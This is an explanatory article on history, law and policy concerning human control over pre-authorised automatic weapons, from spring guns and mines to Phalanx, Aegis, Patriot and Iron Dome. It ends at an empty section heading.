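# Human-control requirements for pre-authorised automatic weapons and defensive responses: history and law

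## What a pre-authorised automatic response is and which law governs it

A pre-authorised automatic response is an action that a system takes when a condition a person set earlier is met, without anyone approving the individual case. Landmines work this way, as do naval guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Some newer drones and loitering munitions (armed drones that circle an area until they find something to attack) can also do this. In each case, a person decides in advance that force is permissible and may be asleep or out of radio contact when the system uses it.

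The central legal and military question about pre-authorised automatic weapons is whether a decision made beforehand can count as human control over a later engagement, meaning one application of force by a system against one target. The answer probably differs from system to system, because the earlier decision can determine much or little of what happens in the engagement. A captain who turns on a ship's gun for ten minutes, with missiles already on the radar, has decided nearly everything about the engagements that follow. Most of it is still undecided when a commander sends a drone to search a district all day for anything shaped like a tank.

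### The parts and the three moments

One example is a warship's gun for shooting down missiles, of which the American Phalanx is the best known. The authoriser is whoever may permit automatic fire, often the captain, who acts under rules of engagement (orders issued in advance that set when and how the military may use force). The trigger condition is the test an object must meet, such as closing on the ship above a certain speed and inside a certain range. The sensor is a radar, and the action is a burst of fire. The limits are the arc of sky the gun covers, how long the automatic mode stays on, which types of target the gun may fire at, and how many engagements it may carry out before someone has to step in. The means of stopping it is a switch with a sailor next to it.

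The weakest point is usually the match between the trigger condition and what the sensor can measure. The captain wants the system to respond to missiles, but the radar measures speed, heading and range, so anything else that is fast and inbound will pass the same test. The sensor pattern that the system treats as a target is called the target profile, and it is always a stand-in for what the authoriser intended.

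The United States has put several of these parts into written policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that a weapon complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so the limits are loose if commanders and operators have only vague intentions.

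Authorisation, activation and engagement are easy to confuse. Authorisation is the decision that a system may respond to a given condition. Activation is switching the system on at a particular place and time. Engagement occurs when a sensor reading matches the target profile and the weapon applies force. Different people may be responsible for authorisation and activation, and the directive allows for this by placing duties of care on those who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" a weapon. On the warship, authorisation may come weeks before an engagement and activation minutes before it, and the engagement itself may last only seconds. With a mine, years can pass between activation and engagement.

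By the third moment, the person may know little. According to an explainer on the treaty talks by the Turkish broadcaster A News, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The person can therefore exercise control only in the first two moments or by interrupting the third. Activation matters because it is often the last time anyone compares the authorisation with the actual surroundings.

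### Automatic and autonomous, in the loop and on it

Engineers often call a system automatic if it follows a simple fixed rule, so that a known input gives a known output, and autonomous if it interprets more complex information about its surroundings and its choices are harder to predict. There is no agreed line between the two. A tripwire is clearly automatic, a drone that sorts camera images into tanks and tractors is closer to autonomous, and a missile-defence computer that ranks a dozen incoming tracks could be classed as either.

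American policy does not use this distinction. The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, rightly calls this test functional, because it depends on the human's role in targeting rather than on how sophisticated the machine is. A gun with a crude speed threshold can therefore count as autonomous, while a missile with advanced image recognition does not if a person picked its target. On the bare wording a landmine might well qualify too, but the directive explicitly excludes mines.

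The 2012 version of the directive said "human operator", while the 2023 version says only "operator". A computer still cannot be the operator, because the 2023 version defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023), which is critical of the policy, noted both the change and the definition.

Within this broad class, the directive distinguishes operator-supervised autonomous weapons. These also select and engage targets by themselves, but their design lets an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The usual examples are Phalanx guns and Patriot missile batteries when their crews set them to fire automatically. A weapon does not meet the definition if the operator's stop command can only take effect after that damage has occurred.

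A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, are a fair example. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, their guidance could pursue a chosen target even after the data link failed, but operators largely flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

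The same analysis cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, as an example of an autonomous weapon with no supervisor. Harpy detects, attacks and destroys radar transmitters without needing a person to pick the particular radar. The analysis calls Harpy only "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but Harpy seems to meet that definition.

The semi-autonomous category is broad and includes much pre-authorised force. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire and track targets, prioritise the selected ones and choose when to fire, so long as an operator has already selected the individual target or the "specific target group". The U.S. Department of Defense gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks as examples of such a group. A model of tank or a general class of target does not qualify, so the weapon is autonomous if the operator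 has only approved attacks on tanks in general.

Academics and journalists more often talk about a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, the system does not attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or stops attacks once the system is active. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is distracted or overwhelmed, an on-the-loop system fires and an in-the-loop system does not. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised. The match is inexact because an operator who selects a group of ten tanks has not approved ten separate engagements.

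### One weapon, several modes

These terms often describe a weapon's setting, though people use them as if they described hardware. The clearest example in Just Security is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can find targets, track them and carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop and makes the drone, as used, semi-autonomous. The same aircraft could fall into any of the three categories, depending on its settings and its orders.

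Outsiders can seldom check which mode a force used. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in the Libyan civil war, and some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked retreating fighters with no link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions. Reports on the Russian V2U, which appeared in Ukraine in February 2025, also conflict, and neither of the two cited here establishes what it did in any particular attack. Just Security, drawing on Ukrainian intelligence, describes it as a weapon that can reportedly complete an attack without an operator. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a single drone and that Russia has come closest, but says some pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

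The Pentagon's rules classify weapons by intended use. When officials decide whether a weapon needs senior approval, they treat it as autonomous if it has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It is exempt as semi-autonomous only if none of its modes is intended to work autonomously. This is sensible for procurement, but the classification is little help in judging a particular attack, which requires asking who decided what, at which of the three moments, and with what knowledge.

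CSIS warns that the choice of target may be moving out of the drone and into the software that gathers sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. Each drone would then only carry out an order, and would look semi-autonomous even though no person had given the order. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software. The concern seems sound, and it applies to any rule under which weapons are inspected one at a time.

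### The law that may apply

No single body of law governs pre-authorised responses. The first to consider is the law on when states may use force. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Governments normally judge case by case whether an armed attack is happening and who is behind it. In a system that strikes back at another state automatically, the trigger condition has to replace that judgement.

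International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how force is used once an armed conflict exists, regardless of which side was in the right at the start. Those who attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These duties already apply to autonomous weapons. A News reports that the dispute is over whether these duties are enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that such weapons make compliance harder because their effects are difficult to predict and limit.

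Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies, and it is much stricter than IHL. Police and border guards may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life, which requires a judgement about the person in front of them. It is hard to see how a sensor that registers a body crossing a line could meet that requirement. Human rights law still applies in wartime, but whether a killing counts as arbitrary then depends largely on IHL.

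Weapons treaties deal with particular devices and bind the states that join them. The most relevant one is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, although states have discussed one for more than a decade.

National policy binds a state's own forces, but it is not international law, and the government that wrote it can change it. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive, told Breaking Defense and other reporters at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an automatic counter-attack on a computer network. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered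 an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no new text had come to light by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to work from.

The same automatic weapon can fall under different law depending on where and when it is used. Using a gun and sensor to protect a warship from a surprise missile in peacetime raises a question of self-defence. In a war, the same equipment comes under international humanitarian law. If it is mounted on a border fence in peacetime and pointed at people, it comes under human rights law. An authorisation written for one of these settings does not apply in another.

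The word "proportionality" is particularly confusing because it has a different meaning in each body of law. In the law on when states may use force, it limits a state's defensive force to what is needed to stop or repel the attack. In IHL, it forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. One missile fired back at a launcher might pass the first test but fail the second if the launcher stands beside a full apartment block.

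### Why states want automatic responses, and what can go wrong

The oldest argument for automatic response is speed. A fast missile may leave a crew only seconds, too little time to study each track and approve each shot. Large numbers of attackers create a similar problem even when they are slow. CSIS counts roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of almost 180 a day. A person could approve a shot at any one Shahed, but would have difficulty when dozens arrive together. American policy allows for both problems within limits. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage only materiel (equipment, not people).

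Lost communications are the third reason. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and many crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. CSIS, which wants the American military to move faster on autonomy, also points out that a strike by a single drone in Ukraine can take three to six people.

These arguments support different kinds of weapons. The arguments from speed and numbers favour a system that is close to what it defends, shoots at objects, and has a crew who can switch it off. The argument from lost communications favours a distant weapon that nobody can contact, so accepting it means giving up both human approval and the ability to stop the weapon. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish within its limits is supposed to break off or ask an operator, but without a link it can only break off.

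The main objection is that circumstances can change after the authoriser has decided. A Just Security analysis describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes before. When the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered to find cover. The analysis says that letting the drones hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and it calls on the Pentagon to clarify whether this is allowed. The existing text already suggests that it is not, at least where the drones cannot tell the original tanks from any others, because they would then be attacking a type of target rather than a group that somebody selected. Non-military circumstances can change too. For example, a ceasefire may have begun, or refugees may have stopped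 beside the road.

All force at a distance has such a gap, as defenders of these weapons can fairly point out. An artillery shell is in the air for some time, and the gunner cannot call it back if a bus turns the corner. But the gunner chose where the shell would land. A weapon that waits for its trigger condition may leave both the place and the victim undecided after the person's part is over, for as long as its limits allow. That leaves little room for a mistake when a gun is active for a few minutes over empty sea, but far more when the tank hunter is active over a whole district for a whole day.

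## Spring guns and mines, the first devices that acted for an absent person

Courts had to deal with weapons triggered by their victims long before radar. A spring gun is a firearm with a wire tied to its trigger, and whoever walks into the wire fires it. English landowners set them in their woods against poachers. North Herts Museum's *man traps and spring guns at burymead* describes wires attached to the gun and stretched at right angles, so that one weapon covered a wide patch of ground. The landowner authorised and activated the gun in one visit, and the engagement came on a later night while he was asleep. The target profile was anything heavy enough to pull a wire. The museum notes that these devices sometimes caught the landowner or his staff.

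### English law and the owner who went away

In 1820 the Court of King's Bench decided *Ilott v Wilkes*. The owner of a wood had hidden nine or ten spring guns in it, and one of them wounded a man who trod on a wire while gathering nuts. The man knew that there were spring guns in the wood, but not where they stood. The judges accepted that the owner could not lawfully have wounded a nut-gatherer if he had been there himself, but they still decided for the owner. Justice Holroyd reasoned that when a trespasser who has express notice of the guns sets one off, the shot is his own act.

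Holroyd's second step was stranger. He reasoned that an owner who stood by, saw the trespasser coming and did nothing to prevent the injury might well be responsible for it, but that this owner was not, because he was absent and could not have prevented anything. The Supreme Court of Connecticut criticised this reasoning in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a case about a man who scattered poisoned meal for his neighbour's trespassing fowls. Both owners intend the same injury and set up the same device, and the only difference is that one of them leaves. On Holroyd's reasoning, an owner escapes responsibility by making sure that he cannot intervene, which creates a bad incentive for anyone who sets an automatic weapon.

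The Connecticut judges also rejected the argument that notice justified the guns. They reasoned that every offender knows the law he is breaking, so if notice were enough, the state could impose death for any offence. They thought even that would be better than spring guns, because a jury would try the case first. With a spring gun, "death is inflicted without the interposition of any intelligent being", and a malicious poacher and a wandering madman run the same risk.

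Parliament legislated against spring guns in 1827. In the Lords debate (Hansard, *HL Deb 06 April 1827 vol 17 cc266-8*), the Marquis of Lansdown said the bill's principle was that no one may do indirectly what he has no right to do directly. He wanted an exception for guns inside houses, because a householder may meet a violent break-in with violence, and the father of the family could be trusted to tell everyone indoors where the guns were. Lord Suffield asked what would happen to sleepwalkers. He also pointed out that a man who finds an intruder in his drawing-room and shoots him despite his willingness to surrender is guilty of murder, and a gun on a wire fires whether or not the intruder would surrender. Lansdown's exception passed by 39 votes to 17.

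The Commons narrowed the exception to the hours between sunset and sunrise. Members then considered a proposal to allow spring guns in market gardens, which thieves often robbed, if the garden had a wall seven feet high with a conspicuous notice on it (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 May 1827 vol 17 cc895-901*). The proposal had merit, because a wall that high would keep people from straying in by accident. It failed by 40 votes to 23, after Lord Milton answered that people who could keep such places could also keep a watchman. Dr Lushington told the House about a friend who had ordered his gardener to load a spring gun with powder only. The gardener ignored this sensible limit and loaded the gun with shot or ball, and it killed a man while the owner was away.

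*Bird v Holbrook*, decided in 1828, concerned a shooting that happened before the Act. A tulip grower near Bristol had lost more than £20 worth of flowers and roots to thieves, so he set a spring gun in his walled garden, with wires across the paths. The plaintiff climbed in to fetch a stray peafowl and had no notice of the gun. He won, and Justice Burrough held that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". The judges did not overturn *Ilott*, because the nut-gatherer in that case had known about the guns.

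### Two rival rules in America

American courts mostly started from the principle that Burrough stated. In *United States v. Gilliam*, the Criminal Court of the District of Columbia held that a man who sets a spring gun without notice is as responsible as if he had been present and fired it. This can be called the stand-in rule, under which a device may do only what its owner could lawfully have done in person. Gilliam's gun had killed a thief in his goose house. The judge refused to allow deadly force against thieves in general, but he allowed it to protect a dwelling from burglary. He told the jury that a goose house within 60 feet of the home and inside the same fence could count as part of the dwelling, and the jury acquitted Gilliam.

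The best-known application is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and wired it to the bedroom door. Mr Briney first aimed it at stomach height, but his wife persuaded him to lower the barrel to the legs. Five weeks later Marvin Katko entered the house to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and he lost much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, although he had pleaded guilty to larceny.

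The Iowa court upheld the award because the Brineys could not lawfully have shot a bottle thief in person. It quoted the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential American summary of civil liability, for the rule that giving notice cannot create a right to use deadly force, which removes the basis of *Ilott*. One judge dissented, partly because the jury had never properly decided whether the couple meant to hit an intruder or only frighten one.

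The Supreme Court of California went further in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Don Ceballos had found pry marks on his garage door and wired a loaded .22 pistol to it. Two days later, while he was out, an unarmed 16-year-old forced the lock and was shot in the face. Ceballos argued that he could have shot a burglar himself, so he could set a pistol to do it in his absence. The court declined to apply the stand-in rule in criminal cases, because a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices "are without mercy or discretion". It added that Ceballos would have lost even under the rule, since a burglary of an empty house threatened nobody's life. The court's rejection of the rule was therefore not necessary to the result, but it is the clearest statement of the opposing view.

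Suppose the owner is away, a neighbour reports smoke, and a fire-fighter forces the wired door. The owner is criminally liable under both the *Ceballos* rule and the stand-in rule, but the stand-in rule requires an extra step to reach that result. An owner at home in the dark might honestly and reasonably mistake the fire-fighter for a violent burglar, and the law often excuses such a mistake. The later edition of the *Restatement* denies that excuse to someone who uses a device. It judges him by who the intruder actually was, because he might have seen his mistake had he been present.

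Suppose instead that an armed robber comes through the same door while the owner's family is asleep upstairs. Under the stand-in rule the owner is justified. He made the same decision and set the same gun, but whether he is a criminal or a lawful defender depends on who came in. The California court took this objection, that liability then "depends upon fortuitous results", from the commentary to the Model Penal Code. Supporters of the rule can answer that the owner takes this risk knowingly, and that it seems harsh to convict him for stopping a murderer. But when he is deciding whether to set the gun, he cannot tell from the rule whether a shooting would be lawful. The fire-fighter gets only a remedy after the injury.

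Legislators solved this by punishing the setting of the device. Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap that can seriously injure the person who springs it, regardless of where the trap is or who that person is. English law has worked similarly since 1827, apart from the exception for houses at night. The Court of Appeal's *Cockburn, R v* (2008) closely resembled the fire-fighter case. Nigel Cockburn had hung a heavy steel object with some twenty four-inch nails above a shed door. An army officer, lawfully investigating the property, pushed the door open with an arm across his face, and a nail punctured his forearm. The jury acquitted Cockburn of wounding with intent to cause grievous harm but convicted him of setting the trap, which required only that he had recognised the risk of death or serious injury.

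The military counterpart of the stand-in rule would let a commander set a weapon to do whatever a soldier at that spot could lawfully do. The fire-fighter example suggests a difficulty with this, because a soldier would have looked before acting. After 1827, some landowners compromised by using "humane" man-traps without teeth, such as the one in North Herts Museum, which held a poacher until a gamekeeper came with the key. The trap still acted on its own, but a person decided what to do with the man it caught.

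### Sea mines and the first treaty on losing control

A naval contact mine works like a spring gun, since the ship that touches it sets it off, but it can also drift away from where its user put it. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid mines that broke loose and kept sinking Chinese fishing and trading boats after the war. Britain wanted a complete ban on unanchored contact mines, and Hague Convention VIII of 1907 was the compromise.

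Article 1 forbids states to lay unanchored automatic contact mines unless the mines become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed. The hour suits a ship that drops mines in the path of a pursuer, because it gives the pursuer time to reach them while they are still live. The article assumes that a person can control a mine he has already released, presumably by staying near enough to watch the area or warn others. The drafters did not define "control", and later negotiators have also had trouble defining it.

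Article 2 forbids states from laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the sole object of stopping commercial shipping. The word "sole" makes this easy to evade, because a government can nearly always name a warship it also hoped to hit. Under Article 3, anchored mines may stay in place for much longer, but states that lay them must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines are no longer under surveillance, the state must notify shipowners and other governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

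The convention thus sets its strictest time limit for mines that nobody can locate, and accepts a watch or a warning for the rest. It has large gaps. Article 3 gives no number of days, and "military needs" is a broad excuse. The text covers only contact mines, which excludes the magnetic and acoustic mines of the Second World War, although its principles may still have covered them. The convention also binds its parties only if every state in the war has joined.

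The International Court of Justice dealt with mines in peacetime in the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 judgment it held Albania responsible because they could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned neither shipping in general nor the approaching destroyers. The Court based this duty to warn on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", rather than on the 1907 convention, which applies in war. A state can therefore be responsible for an automatic weapon in its waters if it knew of the weapon and gave no warning, even without proof of who put it there.

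In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered mines that the United States had laid in or near Nicaraguan ports in 1984. It found that a state breaches the humanitarian principles behind the 1907 convention if it mines waters where other states' ships have a right to pass without giving any warning. Those principles bind even states that are not parties to the convention, which partly makes up for its narrowness. A warning would not have made the mining lawful, because the Court also rejected the American plea of self-defence and held that the mining itself was an unlawful use of force.

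### Land mines that expire

A land mine can outlast the war, the army that laid it and any map of where it is. Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, is the main attempt to regulate land mines by treaty without banning them. It requires an army that uses long-lived anti-personnel mines to keep them inside a marked area, with military personnel monitoring it and a fence or something similar to keep civilians out. The army must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless it hands the area to another state that accepts the same duties.

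Armies cannot fence a minefield that they scatter from aircraft or artillery, so the protocol requires anti-personnel mines laid this way to disable themselves. Under its technical annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. The same standard applies to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside a marked and monitored area.

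This was an advance on Hague VIII, because engineers can design for a failure rate and test it. But the trigger is unregulated during the 30 days. It is as crude as any other mine's, and the battery's limited life does not protect a refugee who steps on the mine on the second day. A deactivated mine also still contains its explosive, and a farmer who finds one cannot tell whether it has deactivated.

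The protocol makes a small exception for mines like the American Claymore, which throws steel balls in one direction. Soldiers may use these mines with a tripwire outside a fenced area for up to 72 hours if the mines are right next to the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out. East Germany, by contrast, kept tripwire-operated fragmentation devices on its border fence for years, aimed at its own citizens.

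### Banning a trigger and exempting a sensor

The 1997 Ottawa Convention drops this approach for anti-personnel mines and bans them completely. It defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A Claymore with a tripwire fits this definition, but the same Claymore does not if a soldier watches the path and fires it with a hand switch. The explosive, the steel balls and the injuries are identical, so the legal difference is whether a soldier decides to fire. A soldier with a switch can see that someone on the path is a child. Once he leaves, the mine no longer threatens passers-by unless someone tampers with it.

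The convention did not exempt anti-personnel mines that expire on schedule. The United States sought an exemption for some of its self-destructing mines during the negotiations, failed to get it, and did not join. The states that joined thus did not accept that a short life makes up for a trigger that cannot distinguish between people. They did accept victim-activated mines that target vehicles, reasoning that a pedestrian will not set off a mine that needs the weight of a tank. But a loaded bus or a tractor may be heavy enough to do so.

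The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions appears to treat sensors in the opposite way. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area, and many of these fail to explode and later kill civilians. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon from the ban if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

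The German SMArt 155 artillery shell is the usual example. It releases two submunitions, which descend slowly while their sensors scan the ground for an armoured vehicle. Each fires at the vehicle it finds, without a person approving the target. Automatic target selection was a humanitarian improvement here, because the alternative was dozens of bomblets that could not select targets at all.

These two conventions can be reconciled because the weapons differ. The SMArt submunition looks for vehicles for a matter of seconds, over a small patch of ground that a gunner has just chosen, while an anti-personnel mine waits for years and responds to people. The exemption's weakness is that its negotiators regulated the target profile far less carefully than they regulated duds. The submunition must be designed to engage a single target object, but there is no standard for how well its sensor must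 tell a tank from a lorry.

### What the limits can replace

Each of these rules makes up for something that a person on the spot would have done, some more successfully than others. Time limits reduce chance encounters. If one innocent person a week uses a path, very probably nobody will come across a mine that is live for an hour, while about four people will come across one that is live for a month. Current drafts on autonomous weapons use the same idea when they limit duration and area. But a time limit does not improve the decision whether to fire if somebody does come.

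Rules about where a device may be used make its crude trigger a more reliable sign of who is there. Lansdown's rule for a house at night and the protocol's rule for fenced minefields both depend on outsiders having no innocent reason to be inside. But emergencies give some people, such as fire-fighters, an innocent reason to enter. A location rule also works only if the weapon stays in place, which is why Hague VIII treats drifting mines more strictly than anchored ones.

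Marking and warning leave part of the decision to the person at risk, who has to notice the sign, understand it and have another route. A merchant captain with a chart can do that, but a small child or a family under shellfire often cannot. The court in *Ilott* treated a warning as permission to injure, whereas later law rightly treats warning as a duty that the user owes even when the weapon is lawful.

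A ban on a type of trigger is the least flexible method and the easiest to enforce. An inspector can see whether a mine has a tripwire without knowing who was supposed to watch the field or whether the map was accurate. But the ban also forbids uses that may be fairly safe, such as a tripwire on an uninhabited island. It works best when the trigger is a simple piece of hardware, and much less well on a drone like the Altius, whose operating mode is a setting.

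### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five parties to the Ottawa Convention decided that its ban was too burdensome and withdrew. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention's operation. Several other parties objected, because the convention does not provide for suspension and a withdrawal by a state in an armed conflict cannot take effect before the conflict ends.

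The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had argued in March 2025 that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Russia never joined the convention and has used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and few people to guard it. Mines slow an attacker and hold ground without soldiers. This is essentially the market gardeners' argument for spring guns, applied to a much more dangerous threat. The governments also promised to comply with IHL and protect civilians.

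The Red Cross, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and other critics replied that states wrote the convention for wartime, so leaving it when war seems likely defeats its purpose. They doubt that anti-personnel mines stop a modern army for long, and point out that most recorded victims are civilians, many of them hurt years after the fighting. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the convention. The mines' military value is hard to judge from outside. Ukraine's experience suggests that dense minefields can badly slow an attack, but those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the convention permits, and artillery and drones covered them.

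All five states remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so they must fence, mark and monitor their long-lived anti-personnel mines, or use mines that meet the 30-day and 120-day figures. But the protocol releases an army from the duties to fence, monitor and clear if enemy action forces it out of the area and makes compliance impossible. This exception could apply in an invasion that overruns the border, which is what these governments want the mines for.

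## Automatic air and missile defence

Air and missile defence is the most respectable precedent for automatic fire because its crews stay at the controls, whereas soldiers who lay mines usually walk away from them. Armed forces have openly used automatic air defences for decades, mostly against objects rather than people and with somebody watching. The think tank CNAS (2021) traces American interest in these defences to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later threat of atomic attack from the air. In the late 1950s, the SAGE computer network combined radar reports and showed operators which defences could reach a target, but the operators still gave the order.

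Faster missiles left less time for the order to fire. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a critical study of air defence, Bode and Watts (2021) link the Phalanx gun to the alarm that followed the sinking.

### How much time there is

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a missile skimming the sea until it is fairly close. Engineers estimate the distance at which it appears with a simple formula:

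d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly around the earth. With a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, d is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 800 metres per second covers it in about 35 seconds.

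The crew gets only part of this time. An interceptor that averages 600 metres per second takes about 8 seconds to travel 5 km. To destroy the missile at least that far from the ship, the crew must therefore launch within 67 seconds of the slower missile's appearance, or within 20 seconds of the faster one's. If detecting and classifying the missile takes 10 seconds, a person has almost a minute to consider the slower missile and 10 seconds to consider the faster one. If six missiles arrive together, that falls to under 10 seconds and under 2 seconds for each.

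Guns fire even later. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, Phalanx in automatic control ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at 3,600 metres. The slower missile would travel between those ranges in 18 seconds and reach the ship 12 seconds later. For the faster missile, those times would be about 7 seconds and less than 5 seconds. In January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

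This calculation justifies automatic fire at low, fast missiles, but not at everything in the air. The same radar could in principle detect an airliner flying at 4,000 metres from about 280 km away, or roughly 20 minutes' flight.

### What the crew sets and what the computer does

In Phalanx's manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer does everything from searching for targets to checking whether they are destroyed. The crew chooses the mode and the directions in which the gun may fire beforehand, and after that can only break off the engagement. A later version added an infrared camera and put a person in the loop for small boats and helicopters. This division is sensible because a low, very fast object heading for a warship is nearly always a missile, whereas a small boat may be a fishing boat.

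Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, allows much finer choices. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew controls the automatic reactions through "doctrine statements", rules that pair a set of conditions with a response. According to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for ship combat systems, people enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

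A doctrine statement might cover any track that approaches from the east, below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, without a friendly reply to the ship's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. IFF is a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The response could be an alert, a recommendation to fire or, in the most automatic setting, a launch. The crew can write such a statement long before a battle and activate it when an attack seems likely. A captain who knows that airliners cross the eastern sector can add a height limit that excludes them, but the computer cannot add it if he forgets.

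Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two engagement modes. In *Patriot Wars*, the army psychologist Hawley (2017) explains that an operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight. The crew sets the mode, decides whether the launchers are ready or on standby, and loads the identification friend or foe (IFF) codes, but the criteria for classifying a target come with the software.

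Hawley had worked on Patriot since the 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a false alarm matters far less than a missed warhead, and few friendly aircraft fly that high. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points to influence an engagement.

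Israel's Iron Dome protects towns and bases from short-range rockets. Its radar tracks a rocket, and its computer predicts where the rocket will land. The system does not engage rockets heading for open ground, and assigns interceptors to those heading for an area the military has marked for protection. The most important decision the military makes in advance is therefore which areas to mark. Public descriptions differ on whether a soldier must approve each launch.

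Iron Dome's trigger condition is unusually good because it measures the expected harm directly, and very few non-hostile objects follow a rocket's path into a town. But automation doesn't increase the supply of interceptors, and in October 2023 Hamas overwhelmed the system by firing thousands of cheap rockets, as the Conway Daily Sun recounts.

Vehicle protection systems have the least time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, so the crew of a tank with Israel's Trophy system can only decide whether to have the system switched on beforehand. That decision depends largely on whether their own infantry are close by. Sentry guns are harder to justify by the need for speed, because they target people on foot. South Korea has tested one on its northern border that reportedly had an automatic mode, although officials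 have said that a soldier decides whether to fire.

### Shots that people approved

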